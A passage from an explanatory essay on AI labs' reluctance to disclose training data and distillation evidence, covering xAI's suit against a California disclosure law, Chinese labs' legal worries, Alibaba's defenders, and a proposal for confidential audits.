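xAI has made the most detailed public argument against disclosure. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI also argues that the law would take its property without compensation and force it to speak, and that customers care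 more about how well a model works than about the data behind it.

Chinese labs could make the same commercial argument, since a full list of data and methods would help ByteDance as much as Anthropic. They also have legal reasons to stay silent, because the United States is threatening sanctions. One source told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. A lab unsure of the answer would take a risk by publishing its logs. Providers' terms can also discourage openness. Huang and colleagues cited OpenAI's terms when they said they would not fully disclose how they had distilled o1.

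Alibaba's defenders say the burden of proof is on Anthropic. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper.

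The accusers have said little about why they keep their logs secret. OpenAI cited security. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that when CNBC asked about Alibaba, Anthropic's spokesperson said only that the problem needed joint action by government and industry. Besides warning distillers, publishing logs could expose other people's conversations where a reseller mixed its customers' requests. Anthropic also has reason to be wary of a court fight over training data, because music publishers are suing it, alleging that it trained Claude on their lyrics without permission.

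These concerns are much weaker reasons to refuse a confidential audit than to withhold the records from publication. An auditor could compare the two sets of files, supervise a re-run, and publish only the number of matching examples and the difference in scores. The lab's datasets and the provider's detection methods would stay secret.
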